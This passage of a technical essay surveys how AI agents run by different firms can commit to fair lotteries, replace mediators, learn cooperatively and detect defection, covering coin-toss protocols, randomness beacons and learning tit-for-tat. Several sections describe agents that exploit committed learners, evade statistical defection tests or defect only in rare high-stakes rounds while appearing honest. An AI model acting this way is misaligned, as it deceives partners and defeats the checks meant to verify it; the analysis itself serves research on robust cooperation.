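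The coin has to be fair. If A's coin lands on 1 with probability 0.7, B can pick 0 and get a result of 1 in 70% of cases. Solan, Solan and Solan (2018), in *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins*, showed how to correct for this when the parties know the biases. Suppose both coins land on 1 with probability 0.7. The parties toss them repeatedly and score each pair of tosses.

| | B's bit is 1 | B's bit is 0 |
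|---|---|---|
| **A's bit is 1** | −0.09 | 0.21 |
| **A's bit is 0** | 0.21 | −0.49 |

If A tosses honestly, the average score is zero whichever bit B picks. After many tosses, the total approximately follows a bell curve centred on zero, even if B chooses its bits strategically. The parties can then let a positive total mean 1 and a negative total mean 0, and they can bring the odds as close to even as they like by using longer sequences.

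### Sealing the bits

Online, messages arrive one after another. If A's bit arrives first, B can read it and pick the bit that gives the result B wants. A deadline doesn't help much, since B can wait until just before it.

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Manuel Blum showed how two people could toss a coin by telephone without either controlling the result. One way to implement his idea is with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

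1. A picks a random bit and a long random string, and sends B the fingerprint of the two together.
2. B picks a random bit and sends it openly.
3. A reveals its bit and string. B recomputes the fingerprint to check them, and both parties add the bits.

B can't read A's bit from the fingerprint, and A can't find a different bit and string that match it. Without the string, B could compute the fingerprints of 0 and 1 and see which one A had sent. Cryptographers call the fingerprint a commitment, but unlike the commitment devices discussed earlier, it binds A only to a bit and not to any later behaviour.

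Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, point out the remaining flaw, which is that A learns the result before B does. If A dislikes it, A can refuse to take the third step and blame a lost connection. Suppose B then agrees to one fresh draw. A gets its preferred side half the time on the first draw and half the time on the second, so its chance is

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

In the uneven concert game, a fair toss gives player 1 an average of 3 and player 2 an average of 1.5. If player 1 can abort once, the averages become 3.5 and 1.25. Player 2 can't prevent this by tossing its own coin after an abort, because player 1 still gets a second chance.

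### A limit on every two-party protocol

A longer protocol can reduce this advantage but can't remove it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered protocols in which the honest party must produce a bit even if its partner quits. The bias is the distance between the probability of a given result and one half, so the single abort above causes a bias of 1/4. For a protocol with r rounds in which honest parties always agree on the result, Cleve's theorem implies that some cheating strategy causes a bias of at least

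1/(8r + 2)

The proof uses each party's fallback bit, the bit it would output if its partner quit at a given point. Before any messages, the two fallbacks are independent, so if they are fair they match half the time. At the end of the protocol they always match. So at some message in between, one party's fallback must match the partner's next fallback more often than it matches the partner's current one. A cheat that wants a 0 checks its own fallback at this point. If it is 0, the cheat sends one more message, which makes the partner more likely to output 0, and then quits. If it is 1, the cheat quits immediately. Cleve averaged the biases from 4r + 1 strategies of this kind and showed that at least one must reach the bound. Stronger encryption wouldn't help, because the cheat only runs the honest program and decides when to stop.

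For more than twenty years, the best known protocols did much worse than this bound. They repeated Blum's procedure and took the majority result, so that an abort spoiled only one of many bits. Their bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Moran and colleagues reduced the bias to 1/(4r − c), where c is a constant. In their approach, the parties learn nothing useful before a secret round and gain nothing by quitting after it, so a cheat has to guess which round it is.

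With 1,000 rounds, Cleve's bound is about 0.0125% and the bias in the newer protocol is about 0.025%. A bias of that size would gain player 1 only 0.0005 points in the concert game. Cleve's theorem is therefore not a serious obstacle to a single draw with modest stakes, if the agents can run that many rounds. The newer protocol also needs more demanding cryptography than Blum's, and Moran and colleagues left a practical version as an open problem.

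### Ways around the limit

If most of the parties are honest, they can produce a completely fair coin. Each party splits its bit into shares and distributes them so that any majority can recover the bit, even if that party quits. Two firms can't use this method alone, since one cheat leaves no honest majority, but they could bring in outside servers. Beimel, Omri and Orlov explain in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that a bias of the order of 1/r is again unavoidable once half or more of the parties may be malicious.

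Another remedy is to penalise quitting. *Tyche* (2024) describes a two-party lottery in which both players seal a bit, and a player who fails to open it by the deadline loses automatically. A player who follows the rules wins at least half the time, whatever the other does, and quitting can only improve the other player's odds. If the outcome can't be awarded to the other player, both can pay deposits that they lose by quitting. In the concert game, player 1 gets 2 by accepting a draw of Stravinsky and 3 on average by forcing a fresh draw, so losing any deposit above 1 would make quitting unprofitable. Both arrangements need someone, or a shared record, to establish who failed to respond. They also punish players who fail to respond only because their connection dropped.

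The parties can also make the result slow to compute. A verifiable delay function takes a set time to evaluate, even for someone with many computers, but anybody can check the answer quickly. All parties post random inputs openly before a deadline, and the function turns the combined inputs into the result. The last party to post sees everyone else's input but can't work out in time which input of its own would help it. Quitting after the deadline changes nothing, because anyone can finish the calculation. Cleve's cheat fails here because the cheating party can't compute its fallback before it has to decide whether to stop.

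The delay calculation must take longer than the period for posting inputs. *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) analyses a source that derives its values from market trades. Without a delay, whoever trades last in the period could compute the results of different possible trades and make the ones that give the best result. The delay must also allow for attackers with faster hardware. If inputs stay open for a minute and an attacker's machine may be ten times as fast as an ordinary one, the calculation must take more than ten minutes on the ordinary machine. This is too slow for agents that have to share a network every second, unless they prepare values in advance.

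*Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) uses a method that needs fewer resources. A blockchain is a shared record to which participants add data in blocks. In the proposed lottery, players reveal their sealed values before a certain block exists, and the result also depends on that block's fingerprint. A player deciding whether to reveal therefore can't compute the result. But the block's producer can, so players must rely on producers not to discard blocks whose results they dislike.

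### Public beacons

Parties that don't want to run a protocol can use a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes random values. They must agree beforehand which future value to use and what each result will mean. Otherwise, one of them could search past values for a favourable one. Three beacons show different ways of dividing trust.

| Beacon | Operators | New values | What users must trust |
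|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Randomness Beacon | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | About one a minute | NIST does not leak or select values before publication |
| drand | League of Entropy, a coalition of 15 organisations | One every 3 seconds | Too few members collude to compute values early, and enough stay online |
| CURBy-Q | NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder, with a seed from drand | About 186 a day in its first 40 days | The laboratory equipment records results faithfully, and the seed is unknown in advance |

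According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each value in its format has 512 bits and combines the output of at least two random number generators. NIST signs and time-stamps each value, which also contains the fingerprint of the previous one, so even NIST can't quietly change an old value. An operator can still look at the next value early. Kelsey's *The New Randomness Beacon Format Standard* (2018) calls the format an exercise in limiting a trusted third party's power. For example, the beacon seals some of its randomness in advance so that users can safely combine several beacons. In February 2025, NIST still listed the format as a draft, although the beacon was online.

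The drand network has no single operator to trust. Its members hold shares of a secret key and use them to sign the number of each round. Any large enough group of members produces the same signature, and the software computes the random value from it. Such a group could compute future values early but couldn't choose them, because each round number has only one valid signature. The members have included Cloudflare, the Ethereum Foundation and the University of Chile. According to the League of Entropy's *Join us as a partner!* page, members must have experience of running critical infrastructure. The service that produces a value every three seconds began on 23 August 2023 (drand, 2023). The League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* page showed no downtime on the main network in the 90 days to 28 February 2026.

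The Colorado beacon, by contrast, gives physical evidence that nobody knew its raw data beforehand. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes how NIST sends pairs of entangled photons to two stations about 110 metres apart. Each station picks one of two measurements at random while the photons are in flight. The results are more strongly correlated than results fixed in advance could be, unless a signal travelled between the stations faster than light. NIST runs 15 million of these trials in about a minute. The university then uses a seed from drand to extract 512 nearly uniform bits from the data.

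The university publishes its statistical test before NIST collects the data, and both the data and the choice of seed are fixed before drand releases the seed. The participants record each step in chains of fingerprints that refer to one another, so no party can rewrite its own record unnoticed without also rewriting the others'. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded. Most of the failures came from software errors during data collection, before the seed was known, so nobody could have caused those failures to avoid an unwelcome result.

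The beacon's main practical drawback is that it is slow. Most values took about three and a half to five and a half minutes, and a request made during the detectors' daily warm-up took around seven hours. Users also still have to trust that the recording equipment is secure. NIST announced the beacon as a free public service in June 2025. For two firms choosing a meeting slot, drand's speed probably matters more than the beacon's extra assurance, but the beacon could suit a rare draw with high stakes.

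### Replacing a mediator

A beacon shows everybody the same value, so it can't give the private recommendations that sometimes achieve more than a public coin. A mediator that all the players trusted could give them. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* how two players can do without a mediator. In their version of Chicken, each player gets 4 if both swerve and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. A public coin that decides who dares gives each player an average of 3. A mediator that picks with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player swerves gives each an average of 3⅓.

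The players begin with a list of these three outcomes, and one of them encrypts it.

1. Player 1 shuffles the list, encrypts both moves in every row, and sends it to player 2.
2. Player 2 picks a row at random. It scrambles the encryption of player 1's move, without changing the move itself, and sends this back.
3. Player 1 decrypts its move but can't tell which row it came from. It then reveals player 2's moves for the whole shuffled list, with the information needed to check them.
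4. Player 2 reads its own move from the row it picked.

If player 2 finds that it should swerve, two rows are possible, and player 1 dares in one of them. Player 2 therefore knows only what a mediator would have told it. Each player also gives a proof that it followed the steps, designed not to reveal the shuffle or the chosen row. The exchange takes five messages.

Player 1 learns its move first and could stop before player 2 learns its own. But unlike in an isolated coin toss, the two players still have to play Chicken afterwards, so player 2 can respond by daring, which limits player 1 to its minimax payoff of 1. Player 1 expects 2.5 if told to swerve and 5 if told to dare, so it does better by continuing. More generally, Dodis and colleagues proved that following a recommendation in a correlated equilibrium always gives a player an expected payoff at least as high as its minimax payoff.

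Their theorem covers every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, if neither player has enough computing power to break the encryption. Imre Bárány had shown that without this restriction, two players who only exchange messages can achieve no more than a mixture of Nash equilibria. The punishment for cheating may also hurt the punisher, so a cheat might not believe the threat. Dodis and colleagues extended the result to credible threats for most equilibria of interest.

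With more players, some may collude. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) worked out how many cheats a group of n players can tolerate. They allowed for a coalition of up to k players who pursue their own payoffs, and up to t others whose aims are unknown and who may only want to cause damage. The smallest group sizes in the last two columns follow from the formulas.

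| What the players have besides private channels | Condition | One selfish player | One selfish and one malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| Known payoffs and an effective group punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |
| A broadcast channel | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | n > k + t | 2 | 3 |

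The limits in the first four rows are exact in the sense that a smaller group would fail in some game, though not necessarily the one the players face. In the last three rows, a cheater may still gain a very small amount. The last two rows also require encryption that nobody can break.

Later work dealt with threats that nobody would carry out and with messages that arrive late. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) proves that n > 3k is still enough if players must have good reason to follow the plan at every point, even after someone has cheated. Four players can therefore replace a mediator when there are no coalitions, whereas an earlier result needed five. The condition becomes n > 4k if messages can take arbitrarily long, because players can't distinguish someone who refuses to answer from someone whose message is on its way. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues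 found in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) that n > 4k + 4t is enough when up to t players are also malicious, or n > 3k + 3t if the players accept a small error.

These methods move trust elsewhere instead of eliminating it. The 2007 paper acknowledges that it replaces the mediator with secure channels and, in small groups, a directory of keys, and suggests that people may find these easier to trust. The formulas also count each agent as a separate player, even though one principal may run several. If a firm controls three of seven agents, they form a coalition of three, but seven players with only private channels can tolerate a coalition of at most two. The other firms would need to know who owns each agent to tell whether the protocol was safe.

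## Committing to a learning algorithm, and inferring a partner's from its behaviour

If a firm commits its agent to cooperate, its partner can see afterwards whether the agent did so. If the firm instead commits the agent to a learning algorithm, even the firm can't say which actions will follow, because the agent's future policy depends on data that nobody has yet. Some of that data comes from the partner's behaviour, so the partner has some control over what the agent learns. A breach is also harder to recognise, because a defection may break the promise or may just be part of the promised algorithm's exploration.

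A single commitment to a learning algorithm can cover many games. Brafman and Tennenholtz's efficient learning equilibrium has to work in every repeated game with a given number of actions, k. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there must be some number of rounds T after which each agent's average payoff is within ε of its payoff in some Nash equilibrium of the real game. Any gain from abandoning the algorithm must also shrink to at most ε within T rounds, except with probability δ. T may grow only polynomially in k, 1/ε and 1/δ, which rules out threats that take exponentially long to work.

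Punishing a partner is the hard part when the game is unknown, because if the partner refuses to explore, the punisher doesn't yet know which actions would hurt it. Brafman and Tennenholtz's punisher first assumes that every untried combination of actions gives the partner nothing. It plays the randomised strategy that would hold down the partner's payoff if this were true, and records the partner's real payoff whenever a new combination comes up. Over any long enough stretch of play, either the partner gets roughly its minimax payoff or less, or the punisher learns the payoff of a new combination. If each agent has k actions, the punisher can learn something new at most k² times. With three or more agents, the punishers may have to communicate to coordinate their random choices.

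### Blocks of learning and play

Trying every combination is infeasible when an agent's policy is a neural network and the environment keeps changing. Clifton and Riché therefore proposed a construction for agents that learn in small steps. It assumes perfect policy monitoring, which means each agent can see from the history whether the other agent's action in each round matched the algorithm it had announced.

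The construction divides time into blocks. In block b, the agent learns for M_b rounds, then spends N_b rounds playing the policy it has learned.

1. If the partner followed the cooperative algorithm throughout the previous block, the agent learns the pair of policies that maximises the welfare function, and then plays its part.
2. If the partner departed from the algorithm at any point, the agent learns a policy that holds the partner's payoff down, and then plays that. It returns to cooperation in the next block.

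Clifton and Riché chose limited punishment over permanent retaliation because they wanted a forgiving arrangement. Limited punishment makes the proof harder, since a block may end before the agent has learned to punish well. They prove in Theorem 3.1 that two agents built this way form a learning equilibrium and reach policies at least locally optimal for the welfare function. The theorem requires that each player get more from these policies than under punishment, and it needs six further assumptions.

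| Assumption | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The payoffs from the learned policies approach their true values at a polynomial rate | Blocks could keep rewarding or punishing by the wrong amount |
| The environment is uniformly ergodic: under any policies, the influence of its starting state fades at a geometric rate | Events in one block could affect payoffs in all later blocks |
| Rewards are bounded | One rare event could outweigh many punishments |
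| A single finite measure bounds the probabilities of the states | Small errors in predicting the state could still cause large errors in average reward |
| The share of time spent on learning shrinks to zero | Gains made during the learning phases could affect the long-run average |
| No algorithm beats the punishment payoff by more than an amount that shrinks geometrically from block to block | A deviator could learn to evade its punishment |

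Clifton and Riché call the second assumption unrealistic and perhaps the most important shortcoming of their framework. In an ergodic environment, the effects of every mistake eventually fade, but some real losses are permanent. For example, a bankrupt firm doesn't recover when its partner starts a new block.

The proof also has a gap, because it counts the payoff from every unpunished block as the payoff from mutual cooperation, although a deviator can earn more in the block where it defects. Suppose firm B defects for a whole block, is punished for a block of the same length, and repeats the cycle. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, it alternates between 0 and −2 and averages −1, the same as if it had cooperated. If a lone defector got 0.5 instead of 0, B would average −0.75, and one block of punishment would no longer deter it.

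Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, avoid this problem by adjusting the length of the punishment. Their agents retaliate for K periods, where

K = (V_d − V_c) / (V_c − V_r), rounded up

V_d is the payoff from defecting against cooperators, V_c is the payoff from cooperating, and V_r is the payoff under retaliation. With the usual payoffs, K is 1. If a lone defector gets 0.5, K is 2 and B's cycle averages about −1.17.

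The agents in this scheme estimate all three values as they play. Jacq and colleagues proved that the scheme is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games, in which no player's position is better than another's. In their simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, ordinary learners eventually stopped benefiting from selfish behaviour. However, the agents must share the times at which they explore, so that none of them mistakes exploration for defection. The proof also assumes that no two agents deviate together.

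### What opponent shaping assumes

An agent that knows how its partner learns can also try to teach it. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) illustrates this with a game in which one agent chooses Up or Down and its partner chooses Left or Right. Down gives the first agent a higher payoff whatever the partner does, but a partner that learns to expect Down will choose Left, which gives the first agent a payoff of 2. If the first agent keeps choosing Up, the partner may learn to choose Right, in which case the first agent gets 3.

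Opponent-shaping methods do this kind of teaching automatically. The best known is LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its own payoff and treats its partner's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent predicts the partner's next learning step, Δθ₂, and tries to raise the payoff it will get after that step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

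Here V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected payoffs, η is the partner's learning rate, and ∇V₂ is the direction in which a small change in θ₂ raises V₂ fastest. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can account for how its own policy changes what the partner learns. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learn to play tit-for-tat.

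To use the formula, the agent needs to know the partner's payoffs, current parameters and learning rate, and must assume that the partner takes a simple gradient step towards its own advantage. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* explains how to relax some of these requirements. The agent can estimate the gradients from samples of play and the partner's parameters from its observed actions, but it still has to assume a learning rule. Levi and colleagues point out that the assumption of a simple gradient step is false when two LOLA agents meet, because each treats the other as a simple learner.

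A later method, M-FOS, learns over many episodes how its choice of policy affects what the partner does next. It does this by trial and error, without an explicit model of the partner. In the version that Levi and colleagues describe, the agents' strategies are reset between episodes, so the shaping agent can practise on the same learner repeatedly. Against a partner that always gave its best reply in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS learned an extortion strategy, which rewards the partner for cooperating but keeps most of the gains. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that game theorists had discovered this solution only a few years earlier.

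A firm that publishes its learning algorithm gives its partner much of the information that the partner would otherwise have to guess to use a shaping method. The partner could use this information to guide both agents to cooperation or to take advantage of the firm.

### Exploiting a committed learner

Many learning algorithms have a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that in the long run no single fixed action would have earned the agent noticeably more. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied what a partner can gain from knowing that an agent uses such an algorithm. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could get by announcing a strategy, possibly randomised, if the other player then gives its best reply.

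They proved that, under mild conditions, the partner can get almost this much per round against any no-regret learner, without knowing which algorithm it uses. In the uneven concert game, player 1 only has to choose Bach every time. A no-regret player 2 learns to follow, so player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If player 1 were the learner instead, player 2 could insist on Stravinsky and both would get 2, so an agent that commits only to no-regret learning lets its partner choose the equilibrium.

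Some learners give away more than this. A "mean-based" learner nearly always chooses the action that would have earned the most in total so far. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions with better records. In this version of Deng and colleagues' example, the partner chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and the partner's payoff is listed first.

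| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The partner's Stackelberg value is 0. The partner would have to play Bottom often to get the 2 at the bottom right, but a learner that expected this would choose Middle.

Suppose instead the partner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half the learner settles on Left, whose total reaches 5, compared with 0 for Right and −500 for Middle. When the partner switches, Left loses its lead within about five rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but making up its deficit takes all the remaining rounds. The learner therefore plays Right for nearly the whole second half, and the partner averages almost 1 per round.

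The learner ends up with about zero. No single column would have earned it more over the 1,000 rounds, so the no-regret guarantee holds, but the learner would have gained about 495 by switching to Middle every time it played Right. The stronger no-swap-regret guarantee rules out this kind of loss, and Deng and colleagues proved that this guarantee limits the partner to the Stackelberg value. The same limit applies if the learner has only two actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or if the two players' payoffs add up to the same amount in every outcome.

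Finding the best plan against a given learner can be difficult. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes that earlier work had no efficient method for general games with mean-based learners, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that optimising a whole sequence of play against a prescribed learner is computationally hard. These results offer a committed firm little protection, because its partner doesn't need the best possible plan and can use the two-step plan above. The partner's position is less secure against several learners, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the partner gets less than the Stackelberg value.

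No-regret learning also fails to support cooperation. Powers and colleagues point out that a no-regret learner defects even against tit-for-tat, because the no-regret guarantee doesn't account for how the partner would have reacted to a different choice. To sustain cooperation, an algorithm has to respond to how its partner behaves or learns, as well as to its own past payoffs.

### Two models of the partner

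An agent using learning tit-for-tat responds to evidence about its partner's algorithm. In this setting the agent sees its partner's actions, but not the probabilities or parameters behind them, so it must infer whether the partner is learning to cooperate. The version in Clifton and Riché's later 2020 paper keeps two policies for itself and two models of its partner.

- The cooperative policy is a neural network trained on the sum of both players' rewards.
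- The punishment policy is a network trained on the negative of the partner's reward.
- The cooperative model predicts what the partner would do if it were also learning to maximise the sum. Its one unknown is a "temperature", which controls how much the partner experiments. The agent uses the value that best fits the partner's actions.
- The unrestricted model is a network trained to predict the partner's actions, whatever algorithm produces them.

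After each episode of 20 rounds, the agent checks whether the unrestricted model explains the partner's recent actions clearly better than the cooperative one. It uses the bootstrap, which draws many random samples, with replacement, from the same data to estimate how far a result might be due to chance. For each sample, the agent compares the actions' average log probability under the two models. It punishes the partner if the average is higher under the unrestricted model in at least a share q of the samples, so a higher q makes the agent more lenient.

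As a simplified example of the cutoff, suppose the cooperative model predicts that the partner will defect in 10% of rounds as an experiment, while the unrestricted model predicts 30%. Each cooperation adds ln(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25, to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the cooperative model, and each defection subtracts ln(0.3/0.1), or about 1.10. A sample of 20 rounds therefore favours the unrestricted model if it contains at least four defections.

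| Defections in the 20 rounds | Samples favouring the unrestricted model | Cutoffs at which the agent punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | None |
| 4 | 59% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.55 and 0.75 |
| 6 | 89% | 0.55 and 0.75 |
| 7 | 96% | 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 |

An honest partner that defects 10% of the time would trigger punishment in about 13% of episodes at a cutoff of 0.55, 4% at 0.75 and 0.2% at 0.95. But a partner that knows the cutoff is 0.95 can defect six times in every episode without being punished. That is four more than an honest partner's average of two, and the extra defections gain it 4 points and lose the other agent 8. The full algorithm is harder to exploit than this, because it keeps refitting both models and averages the result over recent episodes.

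An agent punishes for one episode and announces that it is doing so, which stops its partner from mistaking the punishment for a fresh defection and retaliating. But an agent doesn't punish while its partner says that it is punishing. Under the published rules, an agent that made this announcement in every episode could therefore defect for ever without being punished. The announcements would need their own check.

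### What the experiments found

Clifton and Riché tested the algorithm in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players do best overall if each takes only coins of its own colour, but each has an incentive to take both. The results are averages over ten runs.

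With a cutoff of 0.95, two copies of learning tit-for-tat reached full cooperation in both games. The agent punished a selfish learner effectively, but its own payoff was also low. The third opponent, an "exploiter", knows the cutoff, simulates the test, and defects only if it predicts that the agent won't notice. It still ended up cooperating, presumably because it came to predict that the agent would catch it.

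In practice, an exploiter may not know its partner's cutoff. Clifton and Riché therefore simulated a game between two principals whose agents play 4,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first principal picks a cutoff for its learning tit-for-tat agent. The second picks either a learning tit-for-tat agent and the cutoff for its test, or an exploiter and the cutoff it expects its partner to use. Average payoffs are listed with the first principal's first.

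| Second principal's choice | First uses 0.55 | First uses 0.75 | First uses 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning tit-for-tat, 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −1.44, −0.97 | −1.21, −1.06 |
| Learning tit-for-tat, 0.75 | −0.97, −1.48 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.12, −1.10 |
| Learning tit-for-tat, 0.95 | −0.98, −1.38 | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.11, −1.11 |
| Exploiter, 0.55 | −1.03, −1.41 | −1.19, −1.11 | −1.20, −1.06 |
| Exploiter, 0.75 | −1.06, −1.43 | −1.25, −1.11 | −1.27, −1.03 |
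| Exploiter, 0.95 | −0.91, −1.81 | −1.21, −1.35 | −1.41, −0.98 |

In the only Nash equilibrium of this table, the first principal uses a cutoff of 0.95 with probability 0.88 and a cutoff of 0.55 otherwise. The second uses learning tit-for-tat with a cutoff of 0.55 with probability 0.88, and otherwise the exploiter designed for a cutoff of 0.95. The first principal averages −1.23 per round and the second −1.08. Both do much better than the −2 of mutual defection, but over the 4,000 rounds the first scores 920 points less than it would under full cooperation, and the second 320 less. These losses come early, and in the last ten episodes learning tit-for-tat averaged about −1 against every opponent in the table.

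The bottom row shows how much an exploiter gains from knowing the agent's cutoff. An exploiter that expects a cutoff of 0.95 gets −0.98 if it is right, but −1.81 if the agent is using 0.55. Occasional strict testing therefore limits exploitation. A principal could commit publicly to the odds of each cutoff and let its agent draw one in secret. The agent could publish a cryptographic commitment to that cutoff before play began, as in Blum's coin toss, so that it could later prove it had not changed the cutoff.

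These were small, early experiments, and the exact equilibrium deserves little weight. The second principal gains only 0.08 by exploiting a cutoff of 0.95 instead of using learning tit-for-tat at 0.55, and the standard errors are as large as 0.1. The exploiter looked only one move ahead, and one that planned further ahead might have done better. Each agent also knew the other's rewards, and the cooperative agents shared a welfare function and a family of learning algorithms.

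Clifton and Riché reported in their earlier draft that the tests also needed a fair amount of tuning. In the Coin Game, for instance, two routes to a coin may be equally short. If the agent's model predicted one route and the partner took the other, the agent could mistake a harmless difference for defection. They dealt with this by keeping the agents' policies fairly random.

### Later work on testing and punishing

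Statistical theory has since given tests like this a firmer basis in a simpler setting. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) consider players who have agreed to randomise in a fixed way but see only each other's actions. In the lopsided arrangement described earlier, firm B may defect in a quarter of rounds, chosen at random, while A always cooperates. A therefore cannot tell from a single defection whether B is keeping to its quota.

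One of their two tests keeps a running measure of the evidence against B. In a simple version, A starts the measure at 1 and multiplies it by 1.6 whenever B defects and by 0.8 whenever B cooperates. An honest B defects 25% of the time, which makes the average multiplier exactly 1. If A punishes only when the measure reaches 20, then by Ville's inequality the chance of ever punishing an honest B is at most 5%, however long they play. If B defects 40% of the time instead, the measure reaches 20 after about 55 rounds.

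The delay means that the players have to be more patient. Capitaine and colleagues show that cooperation is an approximate equilibrium if, for every player,

β^τ ≥ (u_max − (1 − γ)v) / (u_max − u_pun)

where β is the discount factor, τ the expected number of rounds before detection, and γ the chance of a false alarm. A player gets v by cooperating, u_max at best and u_pun under punishment, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the lopsided arrangement, A has the weakest reason to cooperate, and its condition requires β^τ to be at least 0.79. If detection took 55 rounds, β would have to be at least 0.996. Deviations too small to detect can continue, but the player gains little from them.

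This test covers only partners that deviate in the same way in every round, because a partner that complies at first lowers the measure and can then defect for longer before the test detects it. In the example, if B keeps to its quota for 100 rounds, the measure typically falls to about 0.007. B could then defect 40% of the time for nearly 150 rounds before the measure reached 20.

The second test prevents this by judging each batch of rounds separately. It works against any pattern of deviation, and the threat of punishment is credible in nearly all situations that arise during play. But it does not limit the total risk of a false alarm across batches. If the risk were 1% per batch, an honest partner would have a 63% chance of being punished within 100 batches.

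Both tests check whether the partner keeps randomising in one fixed way. Learning tit-for-tat requires checking whether a partner's changing behaviour follows the right rule, which these theorems don't cover. Meanwhile, shaping methods have been applied in larger settings. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses one that can handle more than two agents with limited information. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends the approach to language models, which can use the record of earlier episodes in their context to infer how a partner learns.

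### What behaviour cannot reveal

More data may not help an agent distinguish two algorithms that have behaved identically so far. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe two partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma whose behaviour depends entirely on the agent's first move. One always cooperates if the agent starts by cooperating and always defects otherwise. The other does the reverse. The agent never sees how its partner would have responded to the other first move. If the agent defects first and the partner then always defects, the agent can't tell whether the partner would have defected anyway or would have cooperated for ever if the agent had cooperated first.

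A partner may also follow the agreed algorithm while pretending to have different payoffs. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's example, each player sees the other's actions but not its payoffs. They are playing one of two games, and only player 2 knows which. Player 1 chooses the row, and its payoffs are the same in both games.

| | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
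| **Top** | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

In the only equilibrium of game 1, the players choose bottom and right and get 1 and 500. In the only equilibrium of game 2, they choose top and left and get 6 and 9. If they are really in game 2, player 2 can act exactly as the algorithm prescribes for game 1. Player 1 then learns to choose bottom, so player 2 gets 10 instead of 9 and player 1's payoff falls from 6 to 1. Player 2's actions match those of an honest player in game 1, so no test of its behaviour could detect the deception. Brafman and Tennenholtz used this example to prove that an efficient learning equilibrium doesn't always exist when players can't see each other's payoffs. The players who deviate from uncoupled rules by misreporting payoffs to their own algorithm use much the same trick.

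The problem is most serious when the stakes can change. Suppose firm B's agent runs learning tit-for-tat at ordinary stakes but defects in any round whose payoffs are 5,000 times as large. Until such a round arrives, its actions have the same probabilities as an honest agent's, so firm A could not tell the two apart even after a million rounds. In the large round, B gains 5,000 points by defecting against a cooperator. At ordinary stakes, B loses about 1 point per round of punishment, so A would have to punish it for 5,000 rounds to cancel the gain, but learning tit-for-tat stops punishing after 20.

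This loss does not show up in long-run average payoffs. Firm A could detect the difference beforehand only by testing the agent in convincing imitations of a high-stakes round or by obtaining evidence about the algorithm itself, such as its code or a proof of how B trained it.

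## Proving which algorithm a partner trained with and is running

Firm B can offer firm A better evidence than the past actions of B's agent. To show that the agent uses the agreed learning algorithm, B has to establish four claims, and it could cheat on any one of them while being honest about the rest.

- The code is the agreed learning algorithm. Otherwise B could publish one program and run another.
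- The code received the agreed data and rewards. Otherwise B could run the right program on false payoffs, as one of Shah and Marden's deviants does.
- This code, given these inputs, produced these weights. Otherwise B could carry out the agreed training and then deploy a different network.
- These weights produce the agent's present actions. Otherwise B could keep the honest weights on file and let another agent play.

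If the agent keeps learning, every update creates new weights, so B has to establish the last two claims again each time. The claim about data becomes partly easier to check, because firm A took part in the encounters and has its own record of what both agents did. But A has no record of the data that B used before the agents met.

### What a hash of the weights fixes

Before B can prove anything about its weights, it has to commit to a specific set of them. It can do this by publishing a hash of the weights together with a random string, as in Blum's coin toss. If B later changes even one weight, the hash will no longer match.

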